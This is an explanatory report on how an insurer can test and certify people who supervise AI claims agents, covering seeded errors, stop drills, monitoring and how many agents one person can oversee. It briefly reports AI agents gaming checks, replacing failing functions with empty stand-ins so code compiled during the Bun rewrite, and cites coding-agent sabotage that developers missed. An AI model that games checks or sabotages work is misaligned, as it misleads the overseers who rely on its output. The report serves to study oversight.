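A supervisor who catches 12 of 15 wrong settlements has detected 80% of them, but 15 errors are too few to establish that her true detection rate is 80%. With 95% confidence, the result shows only that her true rate is at least about 56%.

The calculation is simplest if the insurer allows no misses. A supervisor who catches a share *p* of errors in the long run will catch all of *n* errors with probability *p*ⁿ. The insurer wants enough errors that someone at or below the minimum standard would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

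n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln p

For a minimum of 90%, the calculation is 2.996 ÷ 0.105 = 28.4, so the test needs 29 errors. On the claims team, 15 of every 240 decisions are wrong, or one in sixteen. The table gives the test size that keeps this proportion.

| Detection rate to be shown | Errors needed, with no misses | Claims in the test | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 224 | 3.7 hours |
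| At least 90% | 29 | 464 | 7.7 hours |
| At least 95% | 59 | 944 | 15.7 hours |
| At least 99% | 299 | 4,784 | 80 hours |

These figures assume that the errors are independent and about equally hard to catch. Using the same wrong excess 29 times would be closer to testing with one error than with 29. If the insurer wants the same assurance about refusals, payments and letters separately, it needs 29 errors in each.

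Requiring a perfect score also fails good supervisors. Someone who catches 95% of errors would fail the 29-error test about 77% of the time. If one miss is allowed, the test needs 46 errors, and the same person would still fail about two times in three. An employer that wants to pass good supervisors as well as stop poor ones therefore needs a longer test or must accept a lower standard of proof.

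The obvious objection is cost, since the 90% test takes a full day of the supervisor's time, another day of her deputy's, and several days of preparation by the handlers. But missing three wrong settlements a day at £200 each costs the insurer £600 a day. The test saves none of that money unless the insurer acts on the result. A broker with five staff might reasonably use a morning's test with 14 errors and keep the agents away from large payments.

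### Why a shorter test would flatter her

The insurer could cut the 90% test to about an hour by making half the claims wrong, since the test would then need only 58 claims to include 29 errors. But people find a larger share of errors when errors are common.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe similar rises across many tasks and attribute them mainly to a shift in the criterion, meaning how much evidence a person wants before saying a target is there. Radiologists and airport security officers show much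 the same pattern as novices.

Reading a claim is different from searching a picture, so those percentages can't be assumed to hold for the claims supervisor. The effect may still help explain the difference between two results on approving agents' commands. In the browser game, about a third of the commands were threats, and players missed roughly one threat in three. Anthropic's paid testers saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones and approved it 86% of the time. The two groups also differed in many other ways, including whether they knew they were looking for threats.

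A one-hour test can still show whether the supervisor knows what a wrong settlement looks like, but the insurer shouldn't treat the score as her detection rate on an ordinary afternoon.

### Good judgement or general suspicion

The sound claims in the test matter as much as the wrong ones. Suppose two candidates take it. Ann catches 80% of the errors and rejects 10% of the good work, while Ben catches 95% of the errors and rejects 50% of the good work. The measure d′, which compares the two rates on the scale of the bell curve, shows who is better at telling them apart:

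- Ann: 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12
- Ben: 1.64 + 0 = 1.64

Ben catches more errors largely because he rejects half of everything that is sound. On an average day with 15 wrong decisions and 225 right ones, and with the earlier costs of £200 for a missed error and £5 for a false alarm, the two would cost the insurer exactly the same:

- Ann: 3 missed errors (£600) and 22.5 false alarms (£112.50), or £712.50
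- Ben: 0.75 missed errors (£150) and 112.5 false alarms (£562.50), or £712.50

Ann is still the better choice. If the insurer told her to be suspicious enough to catch 95% of the errors, as Ben does, then going by her d′ she would reject about 32% of the good work, and her daily cost would fall to about £506. To match that, Ben would have to get better at recognising errors, because changing how suspicious he is wouldn't be enough. He might need training, a clearer screen or more time per claim. The prediction for Ann relies on the bell-curve model behind d′, so the insurer should check it with a second test before changing its instructions.

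### Hiding errors in live work

The supervisor reads 240 real decisions a day, which contain errors at the normal rate, so her ordinary work can supply most of a realistic test. The insurer deliberately adds a known mistake, called a seeded error, and checks whether she catches it.

Airports have tested their X-ray screeners on the job for years. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system shows that the threat was fictional. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass an image test before they go back to work if they fall below a minimum detection rate.

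That 88% may overstate how well they would do against a real attacker. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and by their ratings 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A screener could learn to spot bad editing instead of weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets, but that figure comes from a different source and isn't directly comparable with the 88%.

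The insurer would face the same problem if its seeded claims all had round numbers or came from the same template. Copying the agents' real past mistakes is safer than inventing new ones. After each round, the insurer could also ask the supervisor to guess which claims were seeded. If she guesses well even on claims whose errors she missed, something other than the errors is making the seeded claims recognisable.

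Hunter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, which they call a reliance drill. An investigator puts a mistake in the system's answer, either by editing it by hand or by secretly instructing the model to make a convincing one, and checks whether the user accepts it. Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients, with an error in perhaps one draft in a thousand. They have not yet tested the drills, but they outline a trial with about 150 medical students.

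Seeding one error per thousand decisions would be too slow for the claims team, because presenting 29 errors would take 29,000 decisions, or about 121 working days. Seeding one error a day would take 29 working days, nearly six weeks. If the vendor updates the agents every month, neither test would finish before the version changed. The insurer could instead seed ten errors in the first two weeks after an update. If the supervisor caught all ten, the insurer could be 95% confident that her detection rate with the new version was at least 74%, and could then keep counting.

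### Keeping seeded errors away from customers

Seeding an error means deliberately putting a wrong settlement into a system that pays people. In Hunter and colleagues' email example, the software blocks the doctor from sending anything during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a message is urgent. Hunter and colleagues would never run a drill in live nuclear command and control, where the risk of misleading anyone is always too high.

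On the claims team, the payment system should hold every seeded claim, whatever the supervisor decides. She would see her approval go through as usual, but the system would send no payment or letter. An auditor would then replace the false proposal with the correct one and release the claim the same day. At the end of the day, the auditor would compare the list of errors inserted with the list of errors removed, and investigate any difference before the next day's payments.

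A less obvious risk is that other agents can spread the seeded error before the auditor removes it, by treating the claim as a precedent or copying its figure into a customer's record. The insurer should put the error in a copy of the claim that appears only on the supervisor's screen. It should not seed errors in urgent cases, such as a family with no heating.

### What seeding does to attention

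Seeded errors change the behaviour that the insurer is trying to measure. If 15 decisions a day are already wrong, one more makes little difference. But if the agents improve until only one decision in 240 is wrong, seeding ten more errors among those 240 would make errors eleven times as common, so the supervisor might catch a much larger share during the test than after it.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured the effect of inserted trials on students looking for a letter among similar letters. In one experiment the students had two targets to find, and most of the inserted trials contained the same one. Detection of that target in the real trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other target, which rarely appeared in the inserted trials, rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be due to chance.

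If the insurer seeded only wrong excesses, the supervisor would probably get better at checking the excess and her score would rise, but she might be no better at noticing an unlawful refusal. The insurer should seed every kind of error on its list, and score real errors separately when it learns of them.

Seeding may also make people more suspicious without improving their judgement. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a plan to replace double reading of mammograms with a single reader who would also see many extra images containing a tumour. In the laboratory, using simulated tumours, people found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. They could not recommend a clinical trial. They also describe two studies, one of cell examiners and one of baggage screeners, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback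 improved d′. The evidence is mixed and comes only from tasks that involve inspecting images.

Feedback also needs care. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they miss an inserted target. But Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback on every decision strengthened the low-prevalence effect, apparently because people kept hearing that they were right to say "nothing there". The supervisor should learn promptly about each seeded error she missed, but a daily message congratulating her on 220 correct approvals might teach her to approve more.

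### What phishing drills can and can't do

The largest body of evidence on workplace drills is about phishing, in which attackers send fake emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. Many companies send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health through eight months of phishing drills. The hospital randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no clear difference.

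One reason was that few people absorbed the lesson. More than half of the sessions on the training page ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the people who clicked formally completed the material. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later attack, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An earlier 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that voluntary training after a failed drill didn't help and might have made people more likely to click.

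An insurer therefore shouldn't expect a seeded error followed by a web page to make its supervisor much better. It can still use the result to decide what she may supervise, just as a driving test is useful even if nobody learns to drive during it.

The trial also shows how easily drill results can mislead. Only 1.8% of staff clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. A manager who sent the holiday message in January and the password message in June could have wrongly concluded that staff had improved greatly. Similarly, a harder set of seeded errors could make a good supervisor on the claims team look worse. The insurer can guard against this by giving the same errors to several experienced handlers, to learn how hard the errors are to find, and by including some errors of known difficulty in every round.

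Staff may resent being tricked. Hunter and colleagues warn that people could become anxious, reject too much, or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Employees' reactions to phishing drills have been more mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed the practice, as well as research that found stress and fatigue. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which includes interviews with 25 employees, adds that the training can leave people overconfident.

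At UC San Diego Health, staff knew that drills took place but not when, and the hospital assured them that the results would not affect their employment. The insurer could similarly promise that a failed check won't affect a supervisor's pay or job, but it must affect what she may approve if the check is to protect anyone. Coney suggests sharing results anonymously with the whole team, which works better for forty reviewers than for two.

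### Timing a stop

A stop drill should begin by telling the supervisor what is wrong. An auditor might message her at eleven o'clock that three named agents are using last year's excess, and ask her to deal with it. Because she doesn't have to discover the fault, any delay comes from her tools, her knowledge of the procedure or her employer's rules. The auditor records:

- whether she may halt the agents alone, both in her written job description and in practice
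- how long it takes from the message until the last affected payment is on hold
- whether the right three agents stop and the other nine keep working
- whether anyone delays or reverses her decision, or complains about it afterwards

The second item has to run until the payments stop, because an agent can show as "paused" while payments it has already approved are still in a queue. Each agent settles a claim about every 24 minutes, so three of them settle one every eight minutes. If the deputy has to wait 40 minutes for the director, five more customers get the wrong amount, or 20 if all twelve agents are affected.

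The organisation should also run the drill on a day when the director is away. A rule that the deputy must ask the director's permission may cause little trouble while the director is in the office, but leave nobody able to act when the director is on holiday.

Stopping three agents for half an hour delays about four claims, so the insurer can run the drill on its working agents. A hospital or a power network would need a simulator. Real drills reveal problems that people would miss in a tabletop discussion, such as an expired login or a pause button that also deletes the agents' unfinished work.

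A few drills should be less clear-cut. The auditor could show the supervisor that today's average payment is oddly low, without saying why, and see whether she pauses the agents while she investigates. If she hesitates because the last person to pause them had to explain himself to three managers, she lacks authority in practice, even if it is in her job description. The insurer should count a sensible pause as a success even if nothing was wrong.

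### Reading the record of overrides

How often a supervisor overrules the agents is a poor substitute for testing, because the override rate alone is weak evidence of competence. In the example where the supervisor catches 12 of 15 errors and rejects 18 sound decisions, she overrides 30 decisions a day, or 12.5% of the total. Someone who rejected 30 decisions at random would have the same override rate but catch only about two errors.

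A low override rate can mean that the agents are good, that the supervisor is inattentive, or that she sees the errors but lets them through because her last few overrides caused trouble.

To find out which, someone outside the team should take a sample of past overrides and approvals and decide each claim again without knowing what the supervisor did. The sample must include approvals because they contain the errors she missed. On the same figures, she approves 210 decisions a day, of which three are wrong, so the reviewer would have to recheck 300 randomly chosen approvals to find about four errors. Seeded errors are worth the trouble because the insurer already knows where they are, but the sample can still reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

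The reviewer then looks at what happened after each override. Managers should reverse mistaken overrides, but it is more worrying if they reversed correct ones, or if the supervisor's appraisal criticised her for slowing the team down. A target can also discourage correct overrides, even if nobody criticises the supervisor, as NaviHealth's did. The reviewer should read the team's targets and bonus rules as well as the claims, and talk to the supervisor without her manager present.

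In all of this, employers are still assessing themselves. An insurer can make cheating harder by fixing the pass mark before anyone takes the test, having its internal auditors choose the errors, and keeping failed results on file. Coney also recommends occasionally using outside experts, who are less used to the system and may notice what insiders overlook. These measures are weaker than a regulator's approval, and a company determined to pass its own staff can still set easy questions.

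### The written permission

If the supervisor passes, the insurer should give her a written permission that states exactly what she has shown she can do. British trading firms already issue yearly certificates to the people who approve their algorithms, but the insurer's permission would be narrower and include her test results.

| Item | What the permission might state |
|---|---|
| Person | The claims supervisor, by name; her deputy needs his own |
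| System | The claims agents, with the version, tools and payment limits in use on the test date |
| Task | Burst-pipe claims up to £2,000, excluding refusals |
| Powers | May pause any agent, hold payments and reverse a settlement without asking anyone |
| Evidence | Errors faced and caught, by type; sound claims faced and rejected; minutes taken to stop the agents |
| Expiry | Six months after the test, or earlier if a retest trigger occurs |
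| Issued by | A named person outside the claims team |

The expiry date covers slow changes, including any loss of skill from reading proposals instead of settling claims. Other changes should trigger a retest sooner:

- the vendor replaces the language model underneath the agents
- the agents get a new tool, a higher payment limit or a new type of claim
- the screen changes what the supervisor sees before she decides
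- she returns after a long absence, or becomes responsible for many more agents
- a serious error gets past her and reaches a customer
- her detection rate on seeded errors drops clearly below the rate at which she passed

A retest needn't repeat everything. After switching to a new language model, the insurer could keep the old test claims to check that the supervisor still knows the policy, and add mistakes the new model makes in trials. After a change to the payment limit, the supervisor needs another stop drill and perhaps some larger test claims. The test will still lag behind the system, because the insurer can't seed a kind of error it hasn't yet seen.

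### After a failure

The first job is to protect customers that day, and narrowing what the agents may do is usually the quickest way. If the supervisor missed wrongful exclusions but caught every wrong sum, the agents can keep settling simple claims and pass any that involve an exclusion to the handlers. If 40 claims a day involve exclusions, each of the four handlers gets ten more, so the insurer has a strong reason to fix the problem soon. If she missed errors of every kind, the agents should go back to proposing settlements for someone else to approve, or stop.

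The insurer can then look for the cause. If the deputy and the handlers missed the same seeded error, the fault probably lies in the screen or the documents, so retraining one person would not fix it. If the supervisor caught that kind of error in the test on past claims but missed it in live work, she knows how to spot it but may lack the time. A failed stop drill usually means the director has to change a rule or the IT department has to change a login.

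When a supervisor needs to improve, Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a warning and moving on to a course only if the problem continues. They suggest adding safeguards or restructuring the decisions if many people fail, and removing the AI system from the workplace as a last resort.

A supervisor who retakes the test should face new errors, since she will remember the old ones. The organisation should also limit the number of attempts. Someone who catches 90% of errors has only a 5% chance of catching all 29 in a single test, but her chance of doing so at least once in five attempts is about 21%.

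### What companies have published

No company or AI laboratory appears to have published a test of this kind that its own supervisors must pass. The best-known related rule, reported at Amazon, may not exist. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after several failures of its shopping site, Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the plan was in an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and later published a statement calling reports of new approval requirements false.

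The same statement describes an incident similar to the claims team's trouble with last year's excess. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that this was the only one of the incidents that involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. A senior engineer who signed off the change might have known that the wiki was out of date. But seniority is a kind of credential, and requiring senior engineers to sign off changes would not have tested whether they catch such mistakes.

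Amazon's cloud business did confirm a different safeguard, "mandatory peer review for production access", which it introduced after an incident in December 2025. It blamed the incident on an engineer's overly broad permissions rather than on AI. The Stack pointed out that the company hadn't specified who counts as a peer. The review adds a second person with some power to object, but the announcement doesn't cover whether that person is competent to do so.

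Amazon's engineering leaders have since said in a memo that they are reluctant to define good practice with AI, because they expect any definition written now to look outdated within a year (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They prefer to judge engineers by long-term results for customers and the business, though they admit that these are slow to appear and hard to isolate. Rapid change is a good reason not to write a permanent definition, but a permission that expires in six months doesn't need one. Long-term results would also reveal a poor supervisor only after her mistakes had reached customers.

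Among AI laboratories, Anthropic's experiment with a planted command comes closest to such a test, but the paid testers weren't the company's own supervisors. In a survey of 230 American bank professionals reported by American Banker, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safeguards, more than chose any other answer. The article reports Coney's advice to inject errors but names no bank that does it.

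Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that reviewers who must give repeated approvals soon stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. The insurer could check this on its own team by comparing the share of seeded errors the supervisor catches at 9 a.m. and at 4 p.m. If she catches a much smaller share in the afternoon, another course is unlikely to help, and she needs fewer decisions to approve.

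## How many agents can one person supervise, and what if nobody can check the work?

To give the supervisor fewer decisions to approve, the insurer has to work out how many agents she can handle. Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they wanted one person to control several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots a person can effectively operate at once the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to restore its performance.

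Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each AI agent handling claims can safely work alone for 30 minutes and each check takes the supervisor 6 minutes. The formula gives 30 ÷ 6 + 1 = 6 agents, because she can check five others before the first is due for another check. With twelve agents, she would get back to each one after 66 minutes, more than twice the safe limit. To keep up, she would have to finish each check in 2.7 minutes.

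A robot that gets stuck often stops, so an operator with too many robots can see that she is falling behind. A supervisor of claims agents gets no such signal, because the agents keep paying claims whether or not anyone has checked their work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can properly review. A team can reach that point long before a serious failure gets through, so the twelve-agent team might look well run for months.

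### Why six agents is an upper limit

Six agents would keep the supervisor busy every minute of the day, leaving no time for her four handlers. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay under 70%, she could spend about 25 minutes of each 36-minute round checking work, which is enough for four agents.

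The formula also assumes that agents need her one at a time. If two need her at once, one has to wait. An agent may wait much longer if she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. If each agent waits four minutes on average, the claims team's figure falls to 30 ÷ (6 + 4) + 1 = 4.

They tested the idea on 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest drop came when the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused 63% of the waiting when the work was light and 72% when it was heavy.

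One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Still, a claims dashboard full of forecasts could distract a supervisor in the same way.

Switching between machines takes time too. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the operator has to choose which robot to help, work out its situation, plan what it should do, and give it instructions. The first two steps get harder as robots are added. They think working out each robot's situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. The claims supervisor makes the same kind of switch whenever she turns from a claim about a burst pipe in one house to a disputed receipt in another.

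Neglect time also depends partly on the operator's opinion of the robot. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The further the operator's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further the number of robots they could handle fell below the theoretical limit. Supervisors who misjudge an agent either waste time checking a good one or return too late to a bad one.

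### Measurements with AI agents

Software developers have the most experience of running several AI agents at once, and they usually run only a few. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly did so. Eight typically ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. One had handed small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

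They then gave 16 other developers short coding tasks, with and without a tool that planned the work and showed which agents needed attention. The developers ran 2.31 agents at their busiest without the tool and 3.25 with it, and completed 63% more tasks per minute with it. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that was going wrong. The study left out code review, the part of the work most like the claims supervisor's job. She could end up supervising fewer agents than the developers did, or more if her checks are simpler.

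The consultancy BCG's survey of 1,488 American workers gives weaker evidence for a similar number (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*). According to ITPro, reported productivity rose with a second and third AI tool and fell with a fourth. The survey counted tools instead of agents, and the workers judged their own productivity. Those whose AI work needed more oversight reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026).

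### A million lines in eleven days

Supervising fewer agents doesn't help if a single agent writes code faster than anyone can read it. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent produces 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, and used Claude to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days. The finished change added about a million lines. Reading them all at 40 lines a minute would have taken Sumner about 420 hours, but there are only 264 hours in 11 days.

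He relied on several checks instead, each of which could miss something:

| Check | What it covered | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Whether the code followed the language's rules; at one stage it reported about 16,000 errors | Valid code that did the wrong thing |
| Bun's existing tests | More than a million individual checks of how the program behaves, passed on six platforms with no test skipped or deleted | Behaviour that no test covered |
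| AI reviewers | Every change, by at least two copies of Claude that saw only the change and had to assume it was wrong | Mistakes that the writing and reviewing copies were both prone to |
| Sumner himself | The translation guide, the agents' output, whether the tests had really run, and much of the code beside the original | Anything in the code he didn't read |

Sumner mostly checked whether the other checks worked. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, for example, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. The code compiled, but those functions no longer did anything. The agents also began writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He changed the instructions that produced the bad code instead of correcting each example by hand.

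The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, the release version of the program skipped a step that the developers' version performed. In another, an agent's placeholder number lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached that limit. The new version also fixed 128 older bugs.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he had an interest in reporting success. But he lists the faults in detail, and Anthropic has used the Rust version in its own coding tool since June. The conditions were also unusually good, because he knew the original program intimately and its existing tests didn't depend on the programming language. The insurer has no comparable tests for whether a claims decision is fair.

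### Checking the statement instead of the proof

Some of the AI-written mathematical proofs published in 2026 are also far too long for anyone to read, but they are written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This is a stronger check than testing, because a verified proof covers every case its statement describes. Bun could pass a million checks and still contain faults, since tests only try particular cases.

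A person still has to check that the statement is the right one. In Lean's counting numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negatives. A statement that uses subtraction can therefore mean something its author didn't intend, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. The person also has to check that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions it uses. They need to understand the statement and its definitions, but they don't have to follow millions of lines of argument.

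In both cases, the supervisor now needs to be good at choosing a check and judging what it would miss, rather than at reading the output. This still takes knowledge of the field. Someone who didn't know how Bun should behave couldn't tell whether its tests covered enough.

People don't necessarily check agents' work well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents doing coding tasks, some of which contained hidden faults. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the specific evidence that would have revealed the fault. The number of faults they caught varied widely between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. A supervisor can therefore work hard at checking and feel confident in the result, but still miss a fault because they ran the wrong check.

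### What remains for a person to judge

An ordinary program can check parts of a claims decision, such as whether the agent used this year's excess, added up the receipts correctly and stayed within the policy limit. It can't easily tell whether a pipe burst suddenly, which the policy covers, or had been leaking for months, which it may not cover. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that human oversight is hardest to scale up when work is easy to do but hard to verify. An agent can write a plausible refusal in seconds, but a handler may have to call the plumber to find out whether it is right.

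Advice is even harder to check. A program could confirm that an agent asked a customer about her savings before recommending a higher insurance excess, but not that the recommendation suits her. Two good advisers might disagree about that, and the customer may not find out for years whether she chose well.

Automating the mechanical part also helps less than expected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervisor reviews 240 decisions a day, of which 15 are wrong, and she catches 80% of the errors. A program then corrects the 9 errors that are mechanical, leaving her to find 6 harder ones among the same 240 decisions. If she catches 60% of those, the number of errors reaching customers falls only from 3 a day to 2.4, because she would have caught most of the mechanical ones anyway.

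For the rest, the insurer can fall back on having handlers redo a random sample of claims. This costs as much per claim as doing the work by hand, and it doesn't correct the claims outside the sample. If the insurer can't afford even that, it has no good way to know whether the agents' judgement is acceptable.

### Four ways to reduce the load

The simplest response is to run fewer agents. Six agents instead of twelve would process 120 claims a day, and each of the four handlers would have to take on 30 more, which is probably impossible without hiring. The insurer could instead appoint a second supervisor, which also costs money. A supervisor can also have too little to do, since Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a system when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded.

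An agent with narrower permissions can safely work alone for longer, because it can do less harm before anyone checks on it. If a lower payment limit made it safe to leave each agent for 66 minutes, the formula would give 66 ÷ 6 + 1 = 12 agents. But an agent that can't pay out anything can still wrongly refuse a claim, and small overpayments add up if every agent makes them. Claims above the limit also go back to the handlers, which reduces the saving.

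Automated monitoring could save the most supervision time, because software watches the agents and passes only doubtful cases to a person. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight of many agents as deciding which ones deserve scarce human attention. If the software flagged 40 of the claims team's 240 decisions, the supervisor would have 12 minutes for each flagged claim instead of two minutes for every claim.

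Her result depends on what the software flags. If the 40 flagged claims include 12 of the 15 errors and she catches 80% of those, she catches 9.6, or 64% of the total. To match her earlier 80%, she would have to catch all 12. She should also check some unflagged claims, or she won't find out what the software misses.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy may require different amounts of her time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 240 claims a day, she would have to review 94 claims with the first system and 71 with the second.

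Software can also direct attention to the wrong place. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a security guard whose screen always shows the camera with the most movement, so that during a storm he watches trees. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a monitor that is an AI agent runs the same risks as the agents it watches. Finding a problem also doesn't prevent it, and people may ignore a correct warning. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had warned them. In 2026, agents' unwanted actions at AI laboratories sometimes went unnoticed for weeks, including some described in Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

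The insurer could also split oversight among several people. A handler might judge exclusions, the supervisor might watch the day's figures and stop agents, and an auditor might review samples each week. Some evidence suggests that different checkers find different mistakes. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked who introduced, caught and fixed each error in teams of people and agents. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while people checked whether the results made scientific sense. These figures cover only errors that somebody caught, so they don't show how many the teams missed.

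However, each person may leave a problem to the others, and passing cases on takes time, during which payments may still be going out. Gaube and colleagues warn that people may be unable to oversee systems of interacting agents in real time at all, and that such systems may need guardrails built in before use. If so, the insurer would again be looking at narrower permissions for its agents.

For the claims team, narrower permissions are probably the best place to start, because they still work when the supervisor is tired or distracted. Automated monitoring can then help her find errors within those limits, provided someone measures what it misses. If she still has more work than she can manage, the insurer needs fewer agents or more people.

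### How far a passed competence check extends

Passing a competence check shows only that a supervisor can handle the workload and type of task she was tested on. If the claims supervisor passed with six agents, the insurer doesn't know how she would do with twelve. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that when people supervise several machines remotely, the time they have to intervene is often a better predictor than experience of how well they take over. Her written permission should therefore state how many agents she may supervise and how many decisions she may approve per hour, as well as the kind of claim.

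Changing the method of checking changes the task too. If the insurer introduces a program that checks the sums, the supervisor's old result no longer applies, because the errors left for her are rarer and harder to catch. She also now has to notice when the program isn't working. The insurer could test this by giving her a day's results in which the program has silently skipped every claim from one agent, and seeing whether she asks why that agent's error count is zero.
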